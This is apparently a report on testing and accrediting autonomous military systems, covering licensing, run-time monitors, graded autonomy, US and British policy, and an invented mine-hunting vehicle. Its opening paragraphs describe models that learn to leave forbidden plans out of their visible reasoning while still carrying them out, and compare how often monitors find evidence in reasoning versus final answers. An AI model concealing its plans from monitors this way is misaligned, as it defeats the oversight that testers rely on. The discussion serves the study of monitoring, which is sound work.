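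Training can make a model's reasoning look better to testers while making it less useful to them. If developers penalise a model for writing about forbidden plans, it may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still carrying them out. Some agents' reasoning has also drifted away from ordinary language. In one incident report, OpenAI published plain-language "translations" beside extracts from its agents' reasoning.

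Testers also need the raw reasoning text, which developers often withhold to stop competitors from training on it. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A defence team that received only the final recommendations would have missed most of this evidence.

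Davies and Bearman suggest comparing monitors that can read a model's reasoning with monitors that see only its actions. Testers could adapt this to decision models by asking one group to predict an agent's choices in new situations from records of its past actions, and giving a second group both the records and the agent's written reasoning. If the first group is right 80% of the time and the second 81%, the reasoning has added very little, however convincing it is to read. If the second group reaches 95%, the reasoning is useful for predicting that version of the agent in similar situations, even if it does not fully explain how the agent decides.

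## Assurance without a full decision model

Defence testers who have no reliable model of how a machine decides may still have to advise a commander on whether to use it. Armed forces can restrict the machine to jobs it has done well, or fit it with a simpler device that stops it from causing certain kinds of harm. These options go beyond the two that Porter and colleagues allow, which are to test every situation, an impossible task, or to accept unknown risks. The Naval Postgraduate School's web page *T&E of AI and Autonomy*, which presents other work by IDA, describes a different choice, between fielding systems whose trustworthiness is unknown and letting the lack of evidence limit what the armed forces do.

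Porter and colleagues partly accept that there are other options. Their report recommends fielding hard-to-certify machines for their least risky tasks first, and it covers run-time monitors, though under the heading of cybersecurity. Four years earlier, another team at the institute had based an approach on restricted permission.

### Licences for particular tasks

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes that armed forces license machines much as governments license drivers. An ordinary driving licence lets someone drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes, but doesn't cover driving a bus or running a limousine service. The licensing authority considers evidence such as the driver's age, training, road test and record, and doesn't claim to have proved that the driver will never crash. A military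 authority would likewise license a machine for stated missions and environments, under a stated plan for its use.

Each licence depends on a set of dependability cases. A dependability case consists of a claim (such as "the drone will not crash into obstacles"), the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The evidence can include how the developer built the system, mathematical proofs about its software, test results, and its record in similar conditions.

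Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. Testers find that high winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, so it risks hitting trees, buildings and utility poles. The authority could license it first for light winds over flat terrain, then for either stronger winds or obstructed terrain but not both, and finally for general use. Commanders would have a useful drone early on, and its flights would supply evidence for the next licence.

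Testers would score the drone with "normative oracles", each of which combines a standard of good behaviour, a way of comparing the drone's behaviour with it, and a resulting score. The best argument for licensing is that testers can often judge outcomes without knowing how the machine reached them. For example, they can easily recognise that a vehicle got stuck in rough terrain, even though choosing a good path through it is hard.

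The approach still assumes that the conditions written into a licence are the ones that affect the machine's decisions. Suppose the drone cannot see power lines against a low sun, and all its test flights took place around midday. It would have a perfect record, and its licence for obstructed terrain would not mention the time of day.

Testers could add time of day and any other condition they suspect matters, but the number of trials rises quickly. If they require 299 trials without a failure for each combination of conditions (enough to claim 99% success with 95% confidence), three conditions with two levels each take 8 × 299, or 2,392 trials, and ten such conditions take 1,024 × 299, or 306,176. Licensing is therefore practical only if testers already have a good idea of which conditions matter, which is part of what they would learn from a decision model.

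The comparison with human licences hides this problem. Human licensing works with so few tests because everybody involved already has a decision model of people, though nobody writes it down. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) points out that US naval officials who clear an aircraft for flight certify that it is safe in the hands of a qualified pilot. Engineering analysis supports that clearance, but qualifying the pilot is "largely a trust process". Similarly, an examiner who passes a driver after half an hour on dry roads relies on a lifetime's knowledge of how people see and reason.

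Tate and colleagues say that testing has to address how autonomous modules decide, and their oracles can score a machine's internal processing as well as its actions. However, they found little practical guidance on how to turn evidence into an argument for a licence, or how to combine licences for separate modules into one for the whole system.

A licence can also go out of date. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might also keep it off usable ground. Tate and colleagues would retest such machines periodically, or whenever a monitor detects that their decisions are moving away from the standard. The authority might then narrow the licence or restore the original software.

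### A monitor that enforces limits

Testers have usually tried to establish what a system can do, as the Institute for Defense Analyses (2019) noted in a briefing, but for safety-critical systems it is more important to confirm what the system won't do. Run-time assurance aims to guarantee the latter during operation. A simple monitor checks the system's state many times a second and takes control if the system is about to do something unsafe.

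Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the case for assurance without a full decision model. A learned component may perform very well, but engineers cannot trace anything in its code to a requirement, so they can't rule out unexpected behaviour. They therefore surround it with conventional software that switches to a safe alternative when needed, and ideally they prove mathematically that this works. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but this should not affect safety.

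Suppose a patrol vehicle must never leave an airfield. Its monitor needs to know how far the vehicle could travel before coming to a stop:

d = vt + ½ut² + (v + ut)² ÷ 2a + e

Here v is the vehicle's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect (including the time between checks), u is the greatest acceleration the driving software can command during that delay, a is the deceleration under braking, and e is the possible error in the vehicle's measured position. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a position error of 2 metres:

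d = 5 + 0.25 + 15.125 + 2 ≈ 22.4 metres

At that speed, the monitor must brake as soon as the nearest part of the boundary is 22.4 metres away. The formula assumes the worst possible behaviour from the driving software until the brakes take effect, so this distance is the same for well-trained software and for software that actively steers for the boundary. Calculating it doesn't require a decision model, so IDA's claim is wrong for a hazard like this one.

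The monitor relies instead on assumptions about physics, which can also be wrong. If wet grass halves the deceleration to 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 37.5 metres, and a monitor that still assumed dry ground would brake about 15 metres too late. The same kind of error occurred when the X-62A slightly exceeded its g-force limit. A cautious monitor also restricts where the vehicle can go. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle cannot use any strip of ground less than about 45 metres wide without triggering the monitor. At 3 metres per second, the required distance falls to 5.75 metres, so it could then patrol narrower strips.

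A trustworthy monitor reduces how much testers have to prove about the learned software, as Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, explains. Say the vehicle may leave the airfield at most once in a million hours. To show this directly with 95% confidence, testers would need about three million hours of driving without an escape. But suppose the driving software heads for the boundary at most once in 100 hours, and the monitor fails to stop it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Then the average time between escapes is at least

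100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 hours

Testers could support those two figures with about 300 hours of driving and 30,000 staged approaches to the boundary, all without a failure. They could run many of the approaches in simulation.

The figure of once in 100 hours depends on how the software decides. At another airfield, it might mistake the gravel track along the perimeter for a road and head for the boundary every hour. The vehicle could then escape once in 10,000 hours, even though the monitor works as well as before. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the software and the monitor fail independently. If they share a satellite receiver that an enemy can jam, both may calculate that the vehicle is inside the boundary when it is outside.

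Monitors can also hide faults. Tate and colleagues describe a bug in equipment that broadcasts the position of Boeing's 787 airliner. The developers had built a routine that detected and handled misaligned data, but they did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often the data went wrong or how long the equipment took to recover. The same concern applies to the automatic limits on ACE's agents, since nobody has published how often those limits ended a run.

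The safe alternative must also be safe in the circumstances. Dstl notes that stopping is dangerous in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing, and that a machine that spends most of its time stopped is not much use. In combat, a vehicle that stops whenever it is unsure may be easy to hit.

Run-time assurance is much weaker when the danger lies in a decision that the monitor cannot check with a simple measurement. If an armed drone selects a truck as its target, a monitor can confirm that the drone is inside its assigned area and that no friendly unit has reported a position nearby. It cannot determine whether the drone selected the truck because it was carrying weapons or because it was parked beside a road, as most military trucks in the drone's training images were. The shot would pass every check either way. A monitor that could recognise weapons would need its own perception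 system, and testers would have the same doubts about that system.

A monitor can, however, help testers obtain a decision model. The Department of Defense points out that run-time assurance makes more aggressive exploration safe. Testers could send IDA's hypothetical car towards a real drop at 3 metres per second, with a monitor set to brake 5.75 metres from the edge. If the car normally starts to turn away from a kerb well before that point, they would learn, without risking the car, whether it reacts to the drop.

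### Recording riskier decisions before allowing them

A monitor cannot provide much evidence about when a machine should fire, and live trials of that decision may be too dangerous. For such cases, Porter and colleagues propose graded autonomy, a scheme modelled on the training of doctors. The machine at first does only its least risky task and records what it would have done in riskier ones. It takes on riskier tasks with less supervision as these records provide evidence that it can decide safely.

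Companies already do something similar with cars. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, reported that the Pentagon was considering a version of Tesla's "shadow mode", in which new software runs in the background on a vehicle without controlling it. Porter and colleagues also want machines to have built-in recorders, so that exercises and real missions supply data that a test range could not.

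Suppose a drone finds vehicles for a human gunner and records each time it would have fired. Reviewers examine 600 of these decisions and agree with every one. If the decisions are independent, the team can claim with 95% confidence that reviewers would disagree with fewer than 0.5% of the drone's shots in similar conditions. This evidence is valuable and nobody took any risk to get it, but a rate of 0.5% would still mean 50 wrong shots in 10,000.

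The claim also depends on the reviewers being right. If they see the same blurred image as the drone, they may make the same mistake. Commanders are likely to send a new drone on easier missions first, so the records may contain few of the situations that matter most. An enemy has little reason to fool a drone that cannot fire, so decoys will probably become more common once it has permission to fire, and the earlier records may no longer represent the conditions it faces.

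Porter and colleagues observe that tests with a person intervening do not show how a machine performs alone, and that tests without a person do not show whether an operator could intervene successfully. A good record at one level of supervision is therefore only partial evidence of how the machine will perform when supervision is reduced, and testers need some reason to think that it will decide in the same way at both levels. Graded autonomy can supply much of the data for a decision model, but testers still have to generalise from the data.

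### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, published in September 2025, recommends several of these methods together. It is guidance rather than a directive, and it covers only systems that act physically, which excludes language-model agents that only advise a commander.

The guidebook most clearly demands knowledge of how a machine decides when it tells testers to understand each stage of the OODA loop, which describes decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. This understanding is meant to help them predict what a machine will do in a test and work out how much testing it needs. The guidebook warns that delay or noise in one stage can spread to the rest, and that a machine may fail as a whole even when all its components work. This reasoning is close to IDA's, although Porter and colleagues preferred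 Newell and Simon's scheme because it shows more precisely where a machine is in its task.

To record what happens inside the loop, the department recommends cognitive instrumentation, the kind of recording equipment IDA had called for. The recordings let testers distinguish a coding error from a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. Testers also vary the environment and observe the response. Unlike OVVA, the guidebook does not tell them to write down their predictions first, so a team could explain every result afterwards without testing whether its explanation holds in a new case. The department acknowledges that resources for this method are lacking and that recordings may not be enough to make AI components understandable.

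Most of the other recommended methods rely more on outcomes:

| Method | What testers examine | What they still assume about decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive instrumentation | Records of perception, reasoning and planning | The records include the real causes |
| Task-based certification | Accuracy, speed and safety on realistic tasks | The machine will decide as well in conditions outside the tests |
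| Human performance standards | Results compared with those of trained people | Equally good results mean equally reliable decisions |
| Performance growth curves | How failures and wrong decisions change over time | Future conditions will resemble past ones |
| Run-time assurance | Whether the machine stays within set limits | Any decision within the limits is acceptable |

Task-based certification closely resembles licensure. Testers check whether a machine can perform the tasks a mission needs, not only whether it meets each written requirement. The authority certifies the machine for some tasks and withholds certification for others until there is enough evidence.

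The guidebook is less convincing on continuous testing, meaning testing throughout development and service. It claims that this keeps the behaviour of black-box components "predictable and safe" even if nobody knows how they work. But it also says that such components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios, and that a machine could meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. Frequent testing will catch many faults and unwanted changes, but it cannot make the untested combinations predictable. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red. It would pass repeated tests with red stop signs, and testers would not discover the problem until they showed it something else of that colour.

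### What an assurance case can reveal

The guidebook recommends using assurance cases to bring all this evidence together. Tate and colleagues' dependability cases are a broader version of the same idea. A team starts with a general claim about the machine and divides it into narrower claims until it can support each one with evidence. The team also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and tries to answer them.

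One claim about the patrol vehicle might be that it will stay on the airfield. The team can support this with the stopping-distance calculation, brake tests and measurements of position error. The defeaters include wet grass and jamming, and the team can address both through engineering, without asking how the vehicle chooses its route.

A second claim might be that the vehicle will challenge intruders and leave staff alone. Suppose the team has 500 successful trials, but every intruder in them wore dark clothes and every member of staff wore a bright jacket. To answer this defeater, the team has to test whether clothing causes the vehicle's decisions, for example by having staff and intruders swap clothes.

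Writing an assurance case can therefore show which claims need a decision model, though the case doesn't replace the model. This reduces the work of applying OVVA, since the team can concentrate on the second claim. However, the method works only if somebody thinks of the right defeaters, and the Department of Defense warns that it is hard to judge how much overall confidence a large case justifies.

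### The British approach

Dstl also recommends assurance cases, with evidence about how developers built the system and how it performs. The amount of evidence should depend on the likelihood and consequences of failure and on how widely the armed forces will use the system. A few machines on a short operation may need less evidence than thousands in service for years.

Dstl's guide pays closer attention to training data than the American guidebook, which emphasises the OODA loop. Developers of learned systems express part of what they want through examples, so Dstl treats the data as part of the system's requirements. It wants the assurance case to cover where the data came from, whether the labels are correct, and whether the data contain relationships that the developers don't want the system to learn. Checking the data can help testers identify possible faults in a system whose internals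 they are not allowed to inspect. A team that checked the patrol vehicle's training data might have spotted the bright jackets before any trial, but could not have known from the data alone whether the vehicle had learned to rely on them.

Dstl warns that it is hard to distinguish software that works from software that only appears to work, and advises testers to try to make the system misbehave. If they find no evidence against the system, they probably haven't looked hard enough. The guide also separates the inputs a system should expect in service from all those it could technically accept, and gives special attention to inputs caused by broken sensors or deliberate attacks. It recommends spreading tests evenly in a mathematical sense and also covering differences that are meaningful in context, such as types of weather. Deciding which differences are meaningful again requires some idea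 of what the system responds to.

The 2021 guide is advisory. The Ministry of Defence's binding policy on AI is JSP 936, issued in 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. A decision model would be a good way to meet that principle, but "appropriately" is flexible enough that much less might be enough.

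Dstl says that nobody has yet settled how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk, and that teams must argue each case separately. Where they cannot make a convincing case, Dstl suggests building in safety controls that don't use AI. The braking monitor is such a control for the patrol vehicle's boundary. There may be no equivalent for the armed drone's choice of target, so the commander may have to leave the final decision to a person. That person would still need to know when the drone is likely to be wrong, which the Patriot crews of 2003 did not know about their own system.

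## What accreditation of a decision model would require

Porter and colleagues left the details of accreditation open. US defence policy sets out who accredits models in general and on what evidence, mostly in rules that took effect in late 2024. There seems to be no public record of anyone applying those rules to a decision model, so how they would apply is partly inference.

### Who accredits and who approves

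The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) sets the basic rule that any model supporting a defence decision must be accredited for a specific intended use. The accreditation authority is the person or organisation responsible for approving that use. The effort put into accreditation should be proportionate to the importance and risk of the decision.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) makes the operational test agency the accreditation authority for models whose results replace live data in an operational test. Each armed service has such an agency. A different official, the modelling manager, is responsible for developing, verifying and validating the model. The people who build a model therefore don't accredit it, although they and the accreditors may both work for the service that wants to buy the system.

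The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, oversees a list of programmes but does not accredit models. For those programmes, it approves the overall modelling strategy and reviews the verification and validation plan, which it must receive at least 30 days before the test. It later analyses the results independently and decides how far to rely on them. The test agency must accredit the model before producing any results that count, unless DOT&E grants a waiver. Older DOT&E guidance went further and required the office to agree to the accreditation plan before the agency carried it out.

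Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code also bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. An assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as that testing. An accredited decision model could therefore reduce the number of live trials in a major programme, but not replace all of them.

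### What the department requires in writing

The left column of this table gives the main requirements of Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102. The right column is inference, because neither document discusses decision models.

| Required of any model | What it would mean for a decision model |
|---|---|
| Intended use, with acceptance criteria set at the start | How often the model may be wrong, and about which choices |
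| The model's version | Also the version of the software whose decisions it predicts |
| The variables that testers will compare with live data | The choices the model predicts, such as whether a vehicle stops |
| The conditions testers will vary, and any influential ones they won't | The information the model includes and what it leaves out |
| Validation data that nobody used to create, fit or train the model | New trials, run after the team has stopped adjusting the model |
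| Statistical and systematic uncertainty | The rate of wrong predictions, and the risk that the model has the wrong cause |

Keeping extrapolation to a minimum is the hardest requirement to meet, because testers want a decision model mainly so that they can extrapolate. The Department of Defense wants testers to collect live data in a way that limits extrapolation, and it warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation for part of the operational space.

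The manual allows testers to extrapolate using "physical law or other well-established sources of knowledge", provided they understand the model's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. A decision model supported only by its own validation trials would probably not count as well established. When data are scarce, the manual also suggests breaking a model into parts and validating each part and every connection between them. This resembles the cascading verification IDA proposed, and it gives machines with readable, modular designs another advantage.

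### Whether the rules cover a decision model

Instruction 5000.61's definition of a model includes decision models. Manual 5000.102 uses a similar definition but applies only to models that deliver or support official test results "in lieu of required live data".

Which rules apply therefore seems to depend on what the model is used for. If testers use it only to choose next month's test points, the general instruction applies but Manual 5000.102 probably doesn't. If they use it to justify cancelling live trials, both apply. A commander might also use a decision model in the field, for example to keep a vehicle away from roads with drops at the edge. The general instruction should cover this use, since it applies to models that support defence decisions, but the manual would not make the test agency responsible for accrediting the model.

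The rules may also require less of a team that leaves its decision model unstated. According to IDA, anyone who generalises from test results is already relying on such a model. A team that writes its model down and uses it to replace live trials has to validate it and defend it to an accreditation authority, while a team that makes the same assumption without stating it, by drawing a smooth curve between test points, may never have to do either. Test agencies could correct this by asking every team that generalises about an autonomous system to state what it assumes about the system's decisions.

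### The manual on AI

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but it excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI".

Read literally, this excludes the agents that flew the X-62A and the language-model agents meant for military command. The general instruction on operational testing and the modelling manual don't exclude them, so a decision model of a dogfighting agent would still need accreditation if it replaced live flights in an operational test. But testers of that agent could not rely on the AI manual's requirements for data and access. That manual also doesn't explain how to treat a system that combines an image classifier with a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

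For systems it does cover, the manual's closest requirement to a decision model concerns interpretability, defined as how far people can interpret the AI's decisions. Test agencies must collect data on interpretability and assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Testing Patriot's crews this way before 2003 might have revealed their mistaken trust in its classifications. But the manual sets no minimum score and does not require testers to write down their own model of how the system decides.

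The manual's data rules are stricter. Developers may use training data to build the AI and validation data to tune it, and they share a test set with the testers. A fourth, independent set must not overlap with the other three, and testers must keep it from the developers. It must include unfamiliar examples as well as ones like the training data. Testers could use this set to check a decision model if they had not used it to derive the model.

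### Contract terms for access

IDA had found that developers refused testers access. The 2024 manuals try to solve this problem before anyone signs a contract. Under Manual 5000.101, testers work with the programme manager to seek access to:

- the developer's computing environment
- the training and validation data
- the AI models, including their trained parameters
- the training methods
- software emulations and the documents that describe interfaces.

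Manual 5000.102 adds the contractor's simulations and their results, access to the contractor's experts, and help with improving a simulation as new data arrive.

These terms would let testers do much more than the IDA researchers could. But testers only "inform" the contract, so a programme manager could still trade access for a lower price or an earlier delivery. The stated purpose of access to AI models is also limited to evaluating the developer's performance results, and a developer might argue that this excludes finding out why the system makes its choices.

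A team planning to accredit a decision model should therefore also ask for a record of what the machine perceived and chose at each decision, and for permission to reset the software and replay recorded inputs. It needs notice of every software change and the right to keep using the decision model and share it with other government testers. These terms are cheap to request before the contract is awarded but may be very expensive afterwards, when the developer has no competitor.

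### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The rules rely on DOT&E for independent scrutiny, and the office is now much smaller. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, although the office could later ask for some back. GAO examined how these changes affected IDA, whose analysts support DOT&E and manage its repository of test data.

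According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO's June 2026 report also found that DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 active efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, a route for fielding equipment quickly. GAO reports that DOT&E staff feared the services might use this pathway to avoid some operational tests.

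Leaving the list matters for a decision model because DOT&E's approval and review apply only to programmes on it. The service's test agency would still have to accredit the model, but Manual 5000.102 would not require DOT&E to check its reasoning. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO warned of a risk but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts.

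Researchers outside government are also now less likely to learn whether anyone has accredited a decision model. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported in August that DOT&E had put its published reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Pentagon identity card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, which is a reasonable concern.

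The 2024 rules appear to still be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* recorded a change to the main acquisition instruction in April 2026 but listed no replacement for the instruction on operational testing. Newer documents carry the name of the Department of War, including *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) on cyber testing during development and *DoW Instruction 3600.03* (2026) on testing cyber weapons. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) offers advice on using and accrediting models.

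The department told GAO in March 2026 that it planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year, in response to recommendations to involve testers earlier and make more use of digital twins (continually updated digital copies of a system). The Army expects its revisions to take until the end of 2027. Anyone preparing an accreditation now should check which version of the policies will apply when the official signs it.

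### What simulated soldiers can teach

Defence organisations have already tried to accredit models of decision-making. Combat simulations include simulated soldiers and commanders, and someone has to judge whether they decide as real people would. That judgement cannot be checked against physical laws. Two competent officers may respond differently to the same attack, and nobody can rerun a battle to see what else they might have done.

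Analysts have relied heavily on face validation, in which experts watch the simulated behaviour and judge whether it is realistic. In his 2004 doctoral thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Validating Computational Human Behavior Models*, Simon Goerger studied how well experts do this. He found problems with the consistency and accuracy of their judgements, so a model's approval could depend partly on who reviewed it.

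A high rate of agreement can hide such inconsistency. Suppose two experts each watch 100 decisions by a simulated platoon leader, and each calls 80 of them realistic. They give the same verdict on 70, which sounds fairly good. But if each had handed out those 80 approvals at random, they would have agreed on about 68:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, compares the result with chance:

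κ = (0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the two experts agreed little more often than they would have by chance. An accreditation report that gave only their average approval rate, 80%, would not show this.

Official policy now puts more weight on measurement. Manual 5000.102 requires statistical methods and lists expert review among the alternatives for cases without live data. But Hall and Turner, who support the US Navy's accreditation work, argue in *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (2025) that in practice experts must still make the final judgement on almost every validation, because somebody has to decide whether a difference between model and reality matters for the intended use.

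Hall and Turner control the review more tightly. They give experts the acceptance criteria in advance, because reviewers otherwise start discussing how they would have built the model. The experts also receive any available test data, comparisons with a trusted model, and an analysis of how the outputs change with the inputs. Panels work better with fewer than eight or ten active members. This advice comes from long experience with simulations of equipment, mainly missiles and sensors. Hall and Turner do not report whether it makes experts more consistent, so it may not solve Goerger's problem.

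One of their examples applies directly to decision models. A simulated missile and a real one both steered towards the target and missed, but they took very different paths. Someone who compared only the outcomes might have thought the simulation was roughly right. The analysts had to compare the autopilot and other parts separately to find the sources of error. They also found a stretch of flight where the simulation was more believable than the test data, because the missile's instruments gave implausible readings.

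Testers of an autonomous machine have a big advantage over people who validate simulated soldiers, because they can often reset the machine's software and run it again. This lets them count the model's correct predictions instead of asking whether its behaviour looks realistic. An expert's sense of realism could even be harmful, since a good decision model has to reproduce the machine's stupid mistakes and the expert might reject it because no sensible operator would act that way. Experts are more useful for suggesting rival models, choosing the conditions that matter and judging the consequences of an error.

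### A file for a mine-hunting vehicle

In an invented example, a navy is testing an uncrewed underwater vehicle that searches harbours for mines. When its sonar finds a suspicious object on the seabed, the vehicle takes a photograph. It can classify the object from the photograph or make a second, closer sonar pass before deciding. The vehicle uses mission rules written by people and an image classifier trained on labelled examples, so Manual 5000.101 would apply.

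Murky water ruins photographs but affects sonar much less. The test team believes the vehicle recognises a poor photograph by its low contrast and always responds by making a second sonar pass. If this is right, the vehicle's success in murky water depends mainly on its sonar, which the team has already tested thoroughly in clear water. The team therefore wants to run 60 of the 300 full trials it had planned for murky harbours and cancel the rest.

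| Entry in the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | To support cancelling 240 of 300 live trials in murky water; not for deciding where crews may use the vehicle |
| Decision model | When visibility is below 3 metres, photographs have low contrast and the vehicle makes a second sonar pass |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 95% of predictions correct for dummy mines, with 95% confidence |
| Valid conditions | Visibility of 0.5 to 3 metres; depth of 5 to 20 metres; sand or gravel; two named shapes of mine |
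| Conditions not covered | Weed, deep mud, decoys, a damaged camera |
| Rival models ruled out | The vehicle reacts to dark images; the vehicle reacts to its classifier's low confidence |
| Prediction error | No wrong predictions in 59 trials |
| Consequences of error | If the vehicle skips a predicted pass, it may leave a mine behind |
| Versions | Decision model 1.0; vehicle software 4.2; named camera and sonar |
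| Events that end or suspend accreditation | Changes to software or sensors; too many wrong predictions; twelve months without review |

The team has to derive the acceptance criterion from the intended use. Suppose the navy requires the vehicle to find at least 85% of mines in murky harbours. Sonar trials have shown, with 95% confidence, that a second pass identifies at least 90% of them. In the worst case, the vehicle finds no mines at all when it skips the pass. If a is the share of mines that get one, the navy needs

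0.90 × a ≥ 0.85, so a ≥ 0.944

The team rounds this up to 95%, which would mean finding at least 85.5% of mines. The result combines two claims, each with up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the overall confidence is at least 90%. The result holds only if sonar works as well in murky water as in clear water, which is one reason to keep 60 full trials.

The criterion applies only to mines because a wrong prediction about a rock would not leave anything dangerous behind. If the team had included rocks in its figure, a model that was excellent on rocks but poor on mines might have passed.

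All three models predict a second pass in ordinary murky water, because murky harbours tend to be dark at the bottom and a classifier is usually unsure about blurred images. Counting correct predictions there would give the models the same score and would not rule out the rivals. To separate them, the team first sends the vehicle into shallow, murky water in bright sunshine, where photographs are pale but still have little contrast. A vehicle that reacts to darkness would skip the second pass. The team then covers a dummy mine with silt so that the classifier mistakes it for a rock with high confidence. A vehicle that relies on the classifier's confidence would dismiss the mine without a second pass.

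This second test matters most, because a mine that has lain on the seabed for months may well look like that. The team should repeat both tests several times but not count them among the 59 trials, because it chose the conditions deliberately and they don't represent the usual mix of conditions.

The validation trials can be short, since each ends when the vehicle makes or skips the pass, but they still reduce the saving. The team runs 59 validation trials, 60 full trials and perhaps 20 to separate the rivals, for a total of 139 instead of 300. If the original plan had called for only 100 trials, validating the decision model would have taken more work than it saved.

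The navy's operational test agency would decide whether to accredit the model. Hall and Turner list the usual outcomes as full accreditation, accreditation with limitations, accreditation with modifications, and refusal. Accreditation with limitations fits this file best, because the evidence supports the model only in the conditions the file lists.

### What 59 correct predictions support

If the model were right only 95% of the time, the chance of 59 correct predictions in a row would be

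0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

This is just under 5%, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that the model agrees with the vehicle at least 95% of the time. A run of 58 would not be quite enough, since 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051.

One wrong prediction in the 59 would reduce the supported figure to about 92%, which fails the criterion. A team that wanted to allow for one error would need 93 trials and should fix that number at the start, without stopping early after a lucky run or continuing until the figures improve. If the team changes the model after an error, the trials so far become data used to fit the model. Under the manual's rule against validating with such data, the team would then have to start again from zero.

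The calculation also requires independent trials, so 59 passes over the same dummy mine in one afternoon would not qualify. Ideally, the team would draw each trial at random from the harbours, seasons, depths and mine shapes in the file. The result would then apply to that mix as a whole. If the trials were spread over five harbours, each harbour would have about 12, and 12 correct predictions out of 12 support a claim of only 78% agreement in that harbour.

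Outside the sampled conditions, the 59 trials provide no statistical evidence at all. Suppose none of them took place over weed. Let p be the model's rate of agreement in the sampled conditions and q its rate over weed. The probability of the team's result is

P(59 correct out of 59) = p⁵⁹

and q does not appear in it. The team would have been equally likely to get this result whether the model was always right over weed or always wrong. Running 5,900 trials without weed would not help either.

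The team may still have a reason to expect the model to work over weed. If low contrast causes the second pass, and weed lowers the contrast of photographs, the vehicle should make the pass there too. The evidence for that cause comes from the tests that separated the rival models. But weed might also do something the team hasn't thought of, such as moving in the current and confusing the software that steers the vehicle. A few trials over weed would be sensible before anyone extended the accreditation.

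### When the accreditation ends

Instruction 5000.61 requires a record of the decision model's version, but the version of the vehicle's software matters just as much, because an update to it can make an unchanged model wrong. For example, if an update makes the classifier better at recognising blurred objects, the developer may let the vehicle rely on photographs more often. A decision model that accurately describes version 4.2 of the software would then be wrong about version 4.3.

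The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires programme managers to define what will trigger a new evaluation after fielding, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. Manual 5000.101 requires a plan for detecting changes in the system's design or surroundings that may call for more testing. Neither provides that a software update automatically ends a decision model's accreditation, so the accrediting official should write that condition into the file.

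After each update, it would be better to suspend the accreditation than to end it permanently, and then compare the old and new versions. ACE's engineers reprogrammed their agents almost daily, and no team could run 59 new sea trials each time. The team could replay 1,000 recorded encounters with dummy mines in murky water through both versions. Recordings are good enough here because the vehicle chooses before it acts on the photograph. If the versions choose differently even once, engineers should find out why. If they never do, the team can claim with 95% confidence that they would differ in at most 0.3% of similar encounters. In the worst case, the model's agreement falls from 95% to 94.7%, still above the 94.4% the navy needs. Because the argument now depends on three claims, the overall confidence also falls, though to no less than 85%.

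This shortcut would not work if the camera changed, because the old recordings would no longer show what the vehicle sees. The team would need to run new trials.

Wrong predictions in service should also count against the accreditation, but a single one should not end it. A model that is right 95% of the time will make about two mistakes in 40 encounters. The chance of five or more is below 5%, so five in 40 would be a reasonable point to suspend the accreditation. The vehicle's log records whether it made the second pass, so crews can check a prediction without knowing whether the object was a mine, but they should report at once any case where the vehicle skipped a predicted pass and the object turned out to be a mine.

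The vehicle might stay in use during a suspension. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version, so the navy could go back to version 4.2 while the team checks the new one. The navy would have to confirm that version 4.2 still works with any sensors and maps that have changed since.
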